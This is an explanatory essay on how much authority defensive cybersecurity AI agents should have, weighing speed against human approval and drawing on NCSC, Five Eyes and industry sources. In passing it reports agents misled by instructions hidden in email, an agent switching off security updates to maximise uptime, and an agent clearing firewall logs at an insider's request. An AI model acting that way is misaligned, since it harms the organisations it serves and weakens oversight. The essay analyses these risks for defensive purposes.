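# Does restricting defensive AI agents give AI-driven attackers an advantage?

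## What defensive agents do and what a read-only role leaves to people

A defensive agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step security work for the owner of a computer network. It reads records of logins, connections and running programs, identifies suspicious activity, and traces it from one machine to the next. Such agents usually consist of a large language model connected to software tools, and they work alongside the staff of a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems. Some owners allow an agent to change those systems. Others give it a read-only role, in which it can see logs, code and settings and recommend actions but cannot take them. Attackers also use AI agents, and may run them without anyone approving each action. The question is whether restricting defensive agents therefore puts defenders at a disadvantage.

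Suppose that at 3 a.m. a mid-sized company's agent detects a login to an employee's account from a country where the company has no staff. Soon afterwards, the employee's laptop starts trying passwords on a file server. Within a few minutes, the agent concludes from these records that an intruder is using the laptop. It is only allowed to write a report, so it recommends cutting the laptop off from the network, and the laptop stays connected at least until an analyst wakes up and reads the report. This timing is realistic. Attackers launch 88 per cent of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays, outside working hours, according to THISDAY's *Sophos Report* (2026), a news account of data from the security company Sophos.

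### Before an attack and during one

Before an attack, defenders look for vulnerabilities, the flaws in software or settings that would let an outsider in, and fix them, usually by installing a corrected version of the software (a patch). During an attack, they have to detect the intruder amid ordinary traffic, triage the alerts (sort them by urgency), investigate, contain the intrusion to stop it spreading, and repair the damage. The US standards agency NIST divides this work into identifying, protecting, detecting, responding and recovering. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) uses these categories to work out where AI fits.

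British agencies see uses for AI in both jobs. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists system hardening, threat detection and investigation, and automated response. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is planning a national "Cyber Shield" in which "red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend in real time. A read-only agent can help with either job but cannot finish it, because it cannot install a patch or isolate a laptop.

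### Five levels of authority

Between looking and acting alone there are intermediate arrangements. With the intruder on the laptop, they would work out like this:

| Authority | What the agent does | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Assembles the laptop's login and network records into a timeline | Works out what to do, then does it |
| Recommend | Adds that someone should isolate the laptop, with reasons | Decides, then isolates it by hand |
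| Act after approval | Prepares the isolation and waits | In the loop: approves or rejects |
| Act while a person can stop it | Isolates the laptop at once and alerts the analyst | On the loop: watches, can reverse it |
| Act alone | Isolates the laptop, resets the account, restores the machine from a backup | Out of the loop: audits afterwards |

An agent in a read-only role can both read and recommend, since neither changes a system. The terms for the person's position, such as "in the loop" and "on the loop", match those in the NCSC's interim guidance on AI agents, which Turner summarises in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. Some writers use them differently. Mohsin and colleagues call one of their levels "Human-in-the-Loop", but its agents remove phishing emails and isolate infected machines by themselves while analysts supervise, which puts the person on the loop.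 A company that promises to keep a human in the loop may therefore still have an agent that acts without waiting for approval.

The same authors offer a formula for how much autonomy a task should get:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

A is autonomy, C is the task's complexity, R is its risk and T is the analysts' trust in the system. All four range from 0 to 1, and the two λs are weights. With both weights at 0.5, a task with complexity 0.4 and risk 0.8 gets an autonomy of 0.52 if trust is 0.2, which on the paper's scale means the agent acts after approval. If trust is 0.5, autonomy is 0.7, enough for the agent to act under supervision. Oddly, when trust reaches 1, the last bracket is zero and the agent gets full autonomy however dangerous the task.

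The Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand jointly advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They support giving agents more autonomy in stages as experience accumulates, but still want a person to approve high-impact actions beforehand, however much the organisation trusts the agent.

Simple security tools have long acted without a person approving each action. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) distinguishes automation, in which a tool follows predefined patterns, from autonomy, in which an agent reasons about its approach and adjusts it as it works. A rule that blocks every connection from a listed address is automation, and a security team can read the rule before switching it on. An agent is harder to approve in advance because nobody has written down everything it might do.

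In a survey of security professionals reported in Darktrace's *Chapter 3*, 14 per cent said that AI in their operations centre could take some remedial actions independently, 70 per cent said it could act with human approval, and 13 per cent said it only made recommendations. Darktrace sells defensive AI, so the exact shares deserve some caution, but human approval appears to be the usual restraint, with strictly read-only agents less common.

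### What speeds up and what waits

Agents speed up the search for vulnerabilities. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a trial on the government's own public code. Over a month, teams across nine organisations spent £13,000 on tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for a model, and produced 407 findings at a cost of about £32 each. One team ran every code repository through six AI stages, each checking and challenging the results of the one before. A team member then went over every line, confirmed that the weakness was exposed and dealt with the false alarms. The fixes went through the departments' existing process for prioritising and patching.

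So the £32 excludes staff time, and staff still work at human speed. The agents produced candidate findings "far faster than humans can validate them", according to the case study. Letting the agents install patches would remove some of that delay, but a person or a tool would still have to confirm that the patch breaks nothing.

During an attack, the burden comes from the alerts. Many are false positives, which treat harmless activity as an attack. Mohsin and colleagues cite shares of 80, 90 and "up to 99" per cent at different points in their article. They also cite a study in which security teams faced 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67 per cent of them. Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, puts the median organisation at only about 100 a day, so estimates of the number of alerts evidently depend heavily on who is surveyed and what is counted.

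A read-only agent is useful whichever figure is more accurate, because it can sort and investigate alerts without the power to change anything. In Kohgadai's survey, 72 per cent of the teams already using AI reported cutting investigation time by at least a quarter. His employer sells such tools, but the survey also found that 46 per cent of the teams that had built their own AI tools had scrapped or replaced them.

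A read-only agent has to stop when the response reaches containment. Military writers divide a decision into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* uses this division to argue that AI can cut the time for observing and orienting to almost nothing, but a person at the deciding step keeps the whole cycle at human speed. That seems right, but human speed varies widely, depending largely on whether the person is at work or asleep.

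Suppose the on-call analyst takes 30 minutes to get to a screen after the 3 a.m. alert, 60 minutes to investigate and five to isolate the laptop. These times are invented but plausible. Without an agent, the analyst isolates the laptop at 4:35. A read-only agent investigates while the analyst is getting up, so the analyst needs perhaps ten minutes to read the report and five to isolate the laptop, and finishes at 3:45. If the agent can isolate the laptop once the analyst approves, it finishes at about 3:40. If it can act while a person watches, it might finish by 3:06.

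On these numbers, the approval step is barely faster than the read-only role at night, because nearly all the delay comes from reaching the analyst. A night shift would help almost as much as a new permission. If an analyst were already on duty and read the agent's findings as soon as its five-minute investigation ended, the read-only route would take about 20 minutes.

### The measures

Whether those minutes matter depends on the intruder's *breakout time*, the time from a first foothold to movement onto another system. If the intruder on the laptop needs two hours to reach the file server, every arrangement above contains the attack in time. If the intruder needs 20 minutes, only the agent that can act by itself contains the attack in time at night. If the intruder needs an hour, having a read-only agent determines whether the attack is contained in time. Claims that caution gives attackers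 an advantage therefore depend partly on how real breakout times compare with real response times.

*Dwell time* is how long an intruder is present before someone detects them. A read-only agent can reduce dwell time as much as an agent with more authority, because detection requires only reading. A fall in dwell time is therefore no evidence that agents need more authority, and it does not show that containment has become faster.

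The relevant measure for fixing vulnerabilities is *time to exploit*, the time from a vulnerability's disclosure to its first known use in an attack. The Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker that The Cipher Brief cites, measures the average. The owner tries to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw. If the owner's agent finds a flaw before anyone discloses it, the owner gets a head start, which is one reason early searching is so valuable even when the agent can't change anything. But an attacker may have already found the same flaw privately, in which case the average is little help in estimating how long the owner has.

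Acting hastily can harm *availability*, which is whether a service keeps working for its legitimate users. An agent that isolates the wrong machine, or installs a patch that cuts off staff working from home, harms availability just as an attacker might. Reading and advising carry little risk of this kind, as long as the person who acts on the advice checks it first.

### Permission limits and model guardrails

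Permission limits and model guardrails are often called by the same name. The network's owner sets permission limits. For example, if the agent's account has no right to isolate machines, any attempt to do so fails, whatever the model outputs. Model guardrails are refusals and filters that the developer builds into or around the model to prevent misuse, and customers usually cannot remove them.

With the permission limit, the company would have a good report at 3 a.m., but the laptop would still be connected. A guardrail might leave the report incomplete if the model declined, say, to analyse a malicious program that the intruder had left behind. The company can fix the first problem by changing the agent's permissions, but to fix the second it would need the developer to grant it different access, or it would have to use another model. The permission limit restrains only the defender, while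 a guardrail also hinders an attacker who uses the same model, at least until the attacker gets round it or switches to another.

Loose use of the word "guardrails" adds to the confusion. The Australian Cyber Security Centre uses it for lists of forbidden actions and similar constraints that an organisation adds when it deploys an agent, which makes them closer to permission limits. The distinction matters in one of its scenarios, where an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. A guardrail might or might not have caught the request, since clearing logs can be routine. If the agent had not had permission to delete logs, it could not have deleted them, however the request was worded.

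The same guidance suggests separating a "Reader" role from an "Actuator" role, so that an organisation can keep the power to act narrow and separate from the power to read. Turner reports that the NCSC warned organisations against relying solely on the safeguards built into models. The NCSC published that advice on 20 August 2026 and intends to replace it with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

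### Where the views part

The Cipher Brief's contributor argues that, in some settings, human review is now the step that causes defenders to lose. Dave Chismon in effect replies, in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers can. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that a defender's mistake affects the live systems the defender is trying to protect. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* questions the premise, because attackers who need precision must also involve people and give up speed. Much of this disagreement is about facts: how freely attackers' agents operate, whether attacks move faster than people can approve a response, how machines have fared against machines, how often models refuse defenders' requests, and how much harm a mistaken containment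 does.

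## The case for letting defensive agents act

Advocates of autonomous defence concede that it is risky, but they argue that waiting for a person is risky too, and increasingly so as attacks speed up. The May 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief makes this case more carefully than most, partly because it also covers weapons, where mistakes are worse.

### The decision cycle

The contributor's main point is that having a person at the deciding step limits the whole observe-orient-decide-act cycle to human speed. In an invented example, a security team takes 10 minutes to notice an intrusion, 40 to understand it, 10 to decide on a response and one to isolate the machine, for a total of 61 minutes. If AI cuts noticing and understanding to a minute each, the total falls to 13 minutes, 10 of which are spent deciding. However much faster the AI gets at those two steps, the total stays above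 11 minutes unless the person decides faster or the team lets the AI decide.

Attackers may not accept that limit. The contributor reasons that attackers who let their AI decide and act will complete the cycle orders of magnitude faster than defenders who wait for approval. Human review would then be "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage". Until a few years ago, nobody had to weigh this trade-off, because AI could not carry out a whole operation without people making the decisions.

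The article argues for autonomy only where the difference in speed between attacker and defender decides the outcome. It would leave people in charge of planning, intelligence analysis, logistics and personnel, and it accepts that in routine security work AI can keep making suggestions for people to decide on. Even where speed is decisive, it calls for rules that separate reversible actions from irreversible ones and contained effects from widespread ones, because patching one isolated system is a very different decision from choosing whom to kill.

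On this view, cyber defence is the easier case because failure usually means a compromised network rather than a destroyed building. That is less reassuring where networks run machinery. Burrows (2026), in *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*, reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, listed electricity switching, sluice gates and dam operations among the physical processes that rely on technology. Someone can reconnect an office laptop that an agent wrongly isolates, but if the agent wrongly isolates the computer that controls a sluice gate, reconnecting it may not undo the damage.

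### The 2025 essay behind the warning

As evidence that attackers are pulling ahead, the contributor cites *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay by security specialists Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), and summarises it as a warning that AI will soon attack faster than any human defender can respond. The essay is more tentative than that. Adkins, Evron and Schneier wrote that "we're potentially looking at a singularity event for cyber attackers", and called their predictions about defence "speculations".

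The essay states as fact two developments that had already happened. The AI company XBOW had reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a site where researchers report flaws, after submitting more than 1,000 of them in a few months. Anthropic had disrupted a criminal who used its model Claude to automate an entire extortion operation, including choosing which data to steal and how much money to demand. The essay also argues that an AI agent doesn't have to be better than a human expert at everything to be useful to an attacker. It only has to excel in speed, scale, scope or sophistication.

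The essay describes four overlapping phases in defence. First, AI tools help more researchers find flaws. Companies then make vulnerability research a routine operation, which the essay calls "VulnOps". Next, software makers find and repair flaws automatically before releasing a product. Finally, network owners use agents to find and patch flaws in software they already run, including other companies' products, without waiting for the vendor.

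Only the last phase requires much authority over live systems, and Adkins and colleagues raise the most doubts about that phase. They ask whether the patches would be correct and compatible, and who would be liable for them. They never discuss whether a person should have to approve isolating a machine. The essay therefore supports building defensive AI quickly, but it gives little direct support for removing the approval step.

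In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (The Guardian, 2026), Schneier endorsed advice from the security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to use AI to find vulnerabilities earlier, improve software, watch for unusual behaviour and respond faster to incidents. An organisation could follow most of that advice with agents that never change a live system.

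### When review becomes a rubber stamp

Preventing mistakes could justify the delay of human review, but The Cipher Brief's contributor doubts that review always prevents them. A reviewer who repeats the AI's analysis loses much of the time the AI saved, while one who doesn't can only check whether the result looks roughly as expected. Under pressure, even that check becomes a formality, so review still causes delay but adds little safety.

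The article gives two examples, neither from cyber defence. +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israeli operators, under extreme pressure to strike targets in Gaza quickly, relied on lists from an AI system called Lavender and could not meaningfully verify them. ProPublica reported in 2025 that Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems, and had "digital escorts" in the United States enter the engineers' changes. The escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often did not understand what they were entering.

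These are good examples of empty review, but they don't show that removing the reviewer is the answer. Microsoft could have hired more skilled escorts. The contributor offers two remedies. One is to slow the system down or narrow its scope until people can review it properly. The other is to admit that the machine is deciding and design the controls and accountability to suit. A defender needs a further reason to prefer the second, and the only one given is that attackers are too fast, so the rubber-stamp argument depends on the decision-cycle argument.

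A quick human review may also be more useful than the phrase "rubber stamp" implies. The contributor grants that reviewers catch some obvious errors that AI is bad at recognising. For example, an analyst who knows that the payroll runs tonight can decide within seconds not to isolate the payroll server, without repeating the agent's work.

Putting the person on the loop does not solve the problem either. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), which is about military AI, argues that people who merely supervise also end up rubber-stamping, because they tend to trust the machine, have little time, and think far more slowly than it acts. If that is right, a company whose agent acts while an analyst watches should choose the agent's permissions as though nobody were watching.

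### Orders given in advance

People can also decide beforehand what an agent may do. David Geer, a technology journalist, proposes this in *The Intent Architect* (2026), a prize-winning essay for AFCEA, an association of military communications and electronics specialists. He models the approach on a US Air Force project that fits F-16 fighters with autonomous software. A pilot on board oversees the software and can start or stop particular algorithms.

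In Geer's version for networks, a commander might order an agent to keep core services running 99.9 per cent of the time and to immediately isolate any machine that shows unauthorised movement through the network. The agent acts without asking, and the commander later reviews what it did and considers larger questions, such as whether to switch to a backup provider. Geer expects AI to deal with the 90 per cent of threats that follow known patterns, which would free analysts to investigate the rest.

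This keeps some human oversight. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it while it works, and auditing its actions afterwards. According to the study, all three are necessary and all have limits. Geer relies mainly on steering and auditing, so the wording of the order is very important.

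His own sample order shows how hard such orders are to word. An uptime target of 99.9 per cent allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If an intruder is on a server that runs a core service, the agent can either leave the server connected or use up the month's downtime by isolating it, and the order doesn't make clear which aim comes first. A person would have to settle that in advance for every important server, which is possible but takes much more work than stating an intent.

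### Britain's Cyber Shield

The British government has accepted much of the argument about speed. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, announced plans for a "national cyber shield" in April 2026, and Anne Keast-Butler, director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, said in a lecture on 27 May that her agency had developed a blueprint. Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* reports that the shield's agents would identify threats to energy, water, healthcare, transport and financial services. The NCSC, part of GCHQ, published more detail on 7 July and warned that faster attacks could overwhelm traditional defences and shift the advantage towards attackers, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*.

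The plan to pair red agents with blue ones has six functions, which SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026) lists by name. They differ widely in how much authority an agent would need:

| Function | What it involves | Does it need power to change systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable and explainable AI | AI that owners trust to make significant changes to live systems | Yes |
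| Federated agents | Agents that can identify, trust and communicate with one another | Not in itself |
| Vulnerability discovery and mitigation | Automated workflows for finding flaws and dealing with them | Only for the fixing |
| Coordinated detection and response | Agents in different organisations learn from one another's threats and contain them | Only for the containment |
| National-level scanning | Automated checks of important UK internet addresses for exposed weaknesses | No |
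| National-level mitigation | Automatic blocking of known malicious domains and networks | Yes, though a simple rule could do it |

The organisations that own the networks are supposed to stay in control. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* reports that system owners would authorise the agents to make "safe, reliable, and significant real-time changes". Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* reports that government bodies or regulators might also set limits, and that agents could run national operations on behalf of the UK. A hospital and a national agency could easily disagree about whether to disconnect the hospital's systems during an attack, and the published accounts do not explain who would prevail.

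The NCSC plans to start with agents that find vulnerabilities and threats, and to move on to automated repair later. It would test the agents with network defenders in government and critical sectors before turning to products that companies could sell more widely. The Record reports that scanning already exists in some form but fully autonomous repair does not. The NCSC acknowledges that some functions need "significant progress in research".

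In May the target was to have the system running within five years. The July plan was to "test, iterate, scale", with no dates. But in June the Five Eyes cyber security agencies predicted in a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), that AI would transform both attack and defence within months. If both timelines are right, British defenders will face much faster attacks for years before the system is ready. The programme was still going in November, when *Cyber Shield* (2026), part of the NCSC's annual review, described the aim as "agentic detection, analysis and response".

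### Is approval the slowest step?

The decision-cycle argument is strongest for containment, because isolating a machine takes moments once someone has decided to do it. Even there, advocates can blame approval for delays that have other causes. Geer calls a 20-minute approval window long enough for "total network collapse", but in his example an overloaded analyst takes those 20 minutes to triage the alert, and a read-only agent could do most of that triage.

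Removing human approval may not make repairs much faster. The Cipher Brief's main cyber example is a patch that waits for human review while attackers exploit the flaw. If testing the patch and scheduling its installation take two days, removing a ten-minute approval saves almost no time.

Many of the practitioners who commented on Cyber Shield made a similar point about government networks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs put it most bluntly, asking how autonomous repair could work "on networks that can't run a basic patch cycle" (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK cyber agency plans AI shield for critical networks*). He cited the National Audit Office's finding that nearly a third of government IT is legacy technology, and that half of the vulnerable systems have no fully funded plan for repair. He also cited a government-commissioned study which found that the routers and switches connecting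 office networks to industrial ones routinely go unpatched because neither network's team considers them its own.

Giving an agent more authority would not solve that last problem, since no owner is there to authorise it. Krell added that an agent cannot repair a system that nobody knows about. Better scanning might find systems exposed to the internet, but it would probably miss equipment deep inside a factory or a water plant.

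Kevin Marriott of Immersive, another security firm, asked whether anyone would act on the results of large-scale scanning or whether they would "simply disappear into the abyss". Michael Jepson, who runs penetration testing at CybaVerse, said his team often finds weak passwords, poor monitoring and badly enforced multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). He said many compromises come from failures of process or configuration, which an agent looking for technical flaws would not flag.

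Officials have partly conceded the criticism. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote in the July plan that Cyber Shield "faces significant delivery challenges" and that government could not build it alone. According to a summary from Conventus Law, the NCSC also recommended faster patching and less reliance on legacy systems. On the same day, the government launched a voluntary pledge, with 60 founding signatories, that commits organisations to basic security in their supply chains. A government witness told the UK Parliament that the Government Cyber Action Plan of January 2026 was the response to the audit findings. None of these steps shows how an agent would repair a neglected network. SecurityWeek, however, makes a fair defence of the plan. It argues that remedies for today's basic weaknesses already exist, and that Cyber Shield is meant for future attacks that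 have no remedy yet.

Most of these commentators have a commercial interest in security. Ted Miracco, whose company Approov works in mobile security, agreed that human-speed defence can no longer stop machine-speed attacks, and urged the NCSC to cover mobile devices. Pete Luban said that the shield could help organisations "validate defences faster", which is the kind of service his employer, AttackIQ, provides. Of the 2025 essay's three contributors, Adkins is a security executive at Google, which built one of the bug-finding systems praised in the essay, and Evron runs an AI security company. The Cipher Brief's contributor relies on Anthropic's own descriptions of what its Mythos model can do. Geer writes about security for a living but does not sell it. The advocates may still be right about speed, and the sceptics at security firms have commercial interests too, but these interests are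 a reason to look for independent evidence.

### Is the agent's judgement good enough?

The Cipher Brief's contributor admits that there is not yet evidence to justify trusting most autonomous systems, and calls for adversarial testing and realistic trials before anyone relies on them. Seemant Sehgal, founder of the security-testing company BreachLock, agrees that human analysts alone cannot keep up. But he asks whether automated repair will work as well in live infrastructure as it does in controlled tests, because "the consequences of a misstep are significant".

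Geer is more confident, partly because some AI systems can now produce a mathematical proof that a patch fixes a flaw without breaking the program. This is a strong answer to one worry about automatic patching, but no proof can establish from login records whether an odd login came from an intruder or an employee on holiday. For decisions like that, Geer would have the agent show a confidence score, such as 98 per cent. If the scores are accurate, about one in 50 machines isolated at that level will be harmless. An organisation might accept that error rate for laptops but not for servers that run a hospital.

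Attackers will also try to mislead the agent. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that adversaries can exploit an opponent's reliance on autonomous systems, and that these systems can make mistakes with high confidence when conditions differ from those in their training. Geer accepts that attackers may distract a defensive agent with decoy traffic, and he wants people to watch for it. That is sensible, but the agent may isolate several machines before anyone becomes suspicious.

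### Have attackers removed their own human steps?

The Cipher Brief article first says that adversaries "may not accept" the human limit, and considers what would follow "if" they were willing to remove it. By the end, it states as fact that they "are not waiting for us to decide". The article supports the claim that AI can now carry out an attack from start to finish, but offers much less evidence that hostile states or criminals routinely use it this way.

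The NCSC warns that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. In July 2026 it also said that it had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks across a complete intrusion in real systems. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes a campaign in which AI did most of the work and people stepped in at only a few decision points. The situation may be changing quickly. In December, Haigh titled a new NCSC post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

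The argument can hold even if humans still make a few of the attacker's decisions. Suppose an attacker chooses the target and later chooses which data to steal, but lets an agent do everything in between. If the agent gets from the first decision to the second in 10 minutes, a defender who needs 20 minutes to approve a containment is too slow. The defender has plenty of time to approve a response if the attacker takes a day over each decision, provided that someone has noticed the intrusion.

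## The case for restraint and for fixing weaknesses first

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, agrees that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, and expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as a result. But he advises organisations not to rely on agentic defence yet. His September 2026 post for the NCSC, "One does not simply defend agentically", starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical while "all defensive problems are political problems".

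*Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) explains "political" here as a matter of money, priorities and blame, and gives Chismon's examples: getting the budget to replace an old server, persuading the IT team to find time for patching, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it might break. Attacking is an attacker's whole job, but for a company, defence is "a cost of doing business" that competes with everything else it does.

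### Chismon's argument

As Martin reports it, the argument has two premises and two conclusions:

1. An attacker's AI can usually tell whether it has succeeded, while a defender's AI often can't.
2. A failed attack costs the attacker little, while a failed defensive action can break the live system that the defender wanted to protect.
3. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.
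4. Defenders therefore cannot put AI to work in the way attackers can.

Chismon's examples of clear success are an exploit that works and malware that "calls home" to the attacker. An agent with a signal like that can try something, check the result and try again. When a defensive agent isolates a laptop and the suspicious traffic stops, the result is less clear. The agent may have shut the intruder out, the intruder may already have moved to another machine, or there may never have been an intruder. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), Marcus Hutchins, who writes as MalwareTech and stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, adds that a defender's AI must also work out what the attacker has obtained and whether containment succeeded, while keeping services running and staying within the law.

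Attackers do get clearer signals of success than defenders, but the difference is smaller than the maxim implies. Attackers need to know whether anyone has noticed them, and they can't tell from silence. Some defensive work has a clear test. For example, an agent that repairs a program can check whether the input that used to crash it still does. The claim that defenders lack clear signals is much more true of containment than of code repair.

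Some invented numbers illustrate how failure affects attackers and defenders differently. Suppose an attacker's agent succeeds one time in 20. If the attacker runs it against 100 companies, it breaks into five, and the 95 failures waste little more than computing time, unless the attacker needed to stay hidden. A defensive agent that is right 19 times in 20 still disrupts five things that were working over 100 containments. Chismon mentions a patch that takes down the VPN, the connection that staff use from outside the office, and a firewall rule that breaks a business function. To some board members, he writes, a botched defence that takes down the company's IT would look much like a successful attack, except that the board "can't shout at an attacker over the phone".

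That joke also points to a bias. When an intruder really is on the laptop, waiting can lead to an outage too, and probably a bigger one. If the board gets angry only about outages its own staff cause, staff will wait too long to act.

The argument is weakest where it moves from accountability to the need for case-by-case review. Managers answer for decisions they never saw, and the person who switches on an automatic blocking rule answers for what it blocks. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Five Eyes agencies' guidance on agents, notes that a human remains accountable for an agent's actions and their consequences. That holds whether or not anyone approved the particular action. Accountability therefore requires a named person who decided what the agent may do, which is less demanding than having someone approve every isolation.

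Even so, the two premises weaken a common argument for autonomy, that defenders should have the same freedom as attackers. If Chismon is right, defenders are at a disadvantage mainly because they have systems they could break. A company that drops its approval step acts sooner, but its agent still has trouble telling whether it succeeded, and the company still suffers the damage from the agent's mistakes. Dropping the step helps on balance only where mistakes do little harm.

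### Five tests for automating an action

Chismon proposes judging an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Martin lists the five without defining them, but their ordinary meanings are clear enough to try out on three actions:

| Test | Summarising threat reports | Isolating one laptop | Changing a company-wide firewall rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: how many systems does it touch? | None | One | Every system whose traffic crosses the firewall |
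| Impact: how much harm does a mistake do? | An analyst misses or misreads a warning | One employee can't work for a while | A whole business function may stop |
| Criticality: how important are the systems? | Not applicable | Usually low, depending on whose laptop it is | High |
| Predictability: do people know beforehand what will happen? | The wording varies, but the result is only text | Yes, the laptop loses its connection | Often not, especially on an old network |
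| Reversibility: can someone undo it? | Yes, by going back to the reports | Yes, in minutes | The rule, yes; the lost business, no |

Chismon gives summarising threat reports as an example of a low-risk place to start. According to Heaton, the post describes safe starting points as tasks in which the tool advises a person, works on a limited set of systems, and does nothing that is hard to undo. The firewall rule does badly on nearly every test. Isolating a laptop does fairly well, even though it changes a live system.

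The tests don't specify how to combine the answers. It seems safer to require human approval if any one answer is bad than to average them, since a small reach doesn't make up for a dangerous target. It also seems safer to define permissions by target as well as by command, because the command that isolates a laptop in the sales office could also isolate one that an engineer is using to control a pump. Isolating one laptop has little reach, but an agent with standing permission to isolate laptops could wrongly cut off 500 of them in an hour. A limit of, say, five an hour without approval would keep the total reach small, as the company assumed when it assessed the action.

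For an AI agent, predictability also covers both what an action does and whether the agent will take it. The effect of isolating a laptop is well known, but whether the agent will decide to isolate it is harder to predict. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that an agent may act differently even when it gets the same prompt twice.

In the formula from Mohsin and colleagues, enough trust can justify automating anything. Under Chismon's tests, trust in an agent shouldn't be enough to automate a firewall change. A good record may make the agent's choices more predictable, but it doesn't reduce the number of systems a firewall rule affects or their importance.

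Recorded Future, a security company, similarly recommends matching an agent's autonomy to the consequences of its actions. It would let agents close harmless tickets (records of alerts) quickly but keep a person involved in revoking credentials that live systems depend on. That is sensible, but an agent may close the ticket for a real alert by mistake. The ticket is easy to reopen, but nobody may ever look at it again. An organisation that automates this step should have someone recheck a sample of the closed tickets.

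### The Five Eyes agencies on privilege and oversight

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the joint Five Eyes guidance, covers AI agents in general, not defensive agents in particular. The agencies say an agent should have only the access its task needs, because its access determines how much damage it can do.

In one of their scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once. An attacker later takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's access, and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs show a trusted agent at work, which delays detection. An agent with the power to isolate machines would be at least as useful to an attacker, who could use it to cut off the defenders' computers.

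The agencies also warn that attackers can hide instructions in an email to mislead an agent that monitors the inbox. Defensive agents are especially exposed to this, since much of what they read comes from attackers. A read-only role limits the result to a bad report, though it doesn't prevent the manipulation. In another example, which involves no attacker, an agent told to maximise uptime might turn off security updates because they require restarts.

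The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. They would have a person approve system resets and the deletion of critical records. They suggest that several agents should have to agree on moderate-stakes actions, and that for high-stakes ones a person should have to approve as well. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and should get temporary credentials for powerful actions. One reason for these precautions is that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The NCSC's later interim guidance has organisations choose the level of autonomy first, and Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, explains that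 this choice determines how strong the other controls need to be.

Some of the joint advice doesn't suit defence well. The agencies want an uncertain agent to stop and refer the matter to a person, and they put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of "efficiency gains". A purchasing agent that stops makes an order late, but an intruder stays connected when a defensive agent stops at 3 a.m., so stopping isn't a safe default. The agencies' advice to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility is more useful for defence, as long as the organisation also assesses the impact of waiting.

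### Prevention before reaction

MalwareTech thinks the debate about fast defensive AI starts too late in an attack, when the intruder is already inside. Attacks were running at machine speed by 2003, when a self-spreading program called SQL Slammer doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable system in under 10 minutes. No analyst could have approved a response in time, but machines without the flaw Slammer exploited were safe however fast it spread.

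He also doubts that faster analysis helps much when the rest of the organisation is slow. If an organisation needs 30 minutes to remove an attacker who needs 29 to spread, the attacker wins even if an AI reads the alert instantly. In many companies the security team doesn't control the response, and other departments have to discuss it first, which can take days. This is a good argument against buying AI that only sorts alerts, but a weaker one against letting an agent isolate machines, because that would shorten the 30 minutes.

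Prevention consists mostly of familiar measures. Heaton lists the basics for a small business: knowing which systems outsiders can reach from the internet, installing security updates within days, retiring or isolating anything that no longer gets them, and using strong authentication wherever possible. MalwareTech puts more emphasis on limiting what attackers can do once they get in. Each machine should have its own administrator password, each account should have only the privileges it needs, and firewalls should block unnecessary connections between machines, a practice called *segmentation*.

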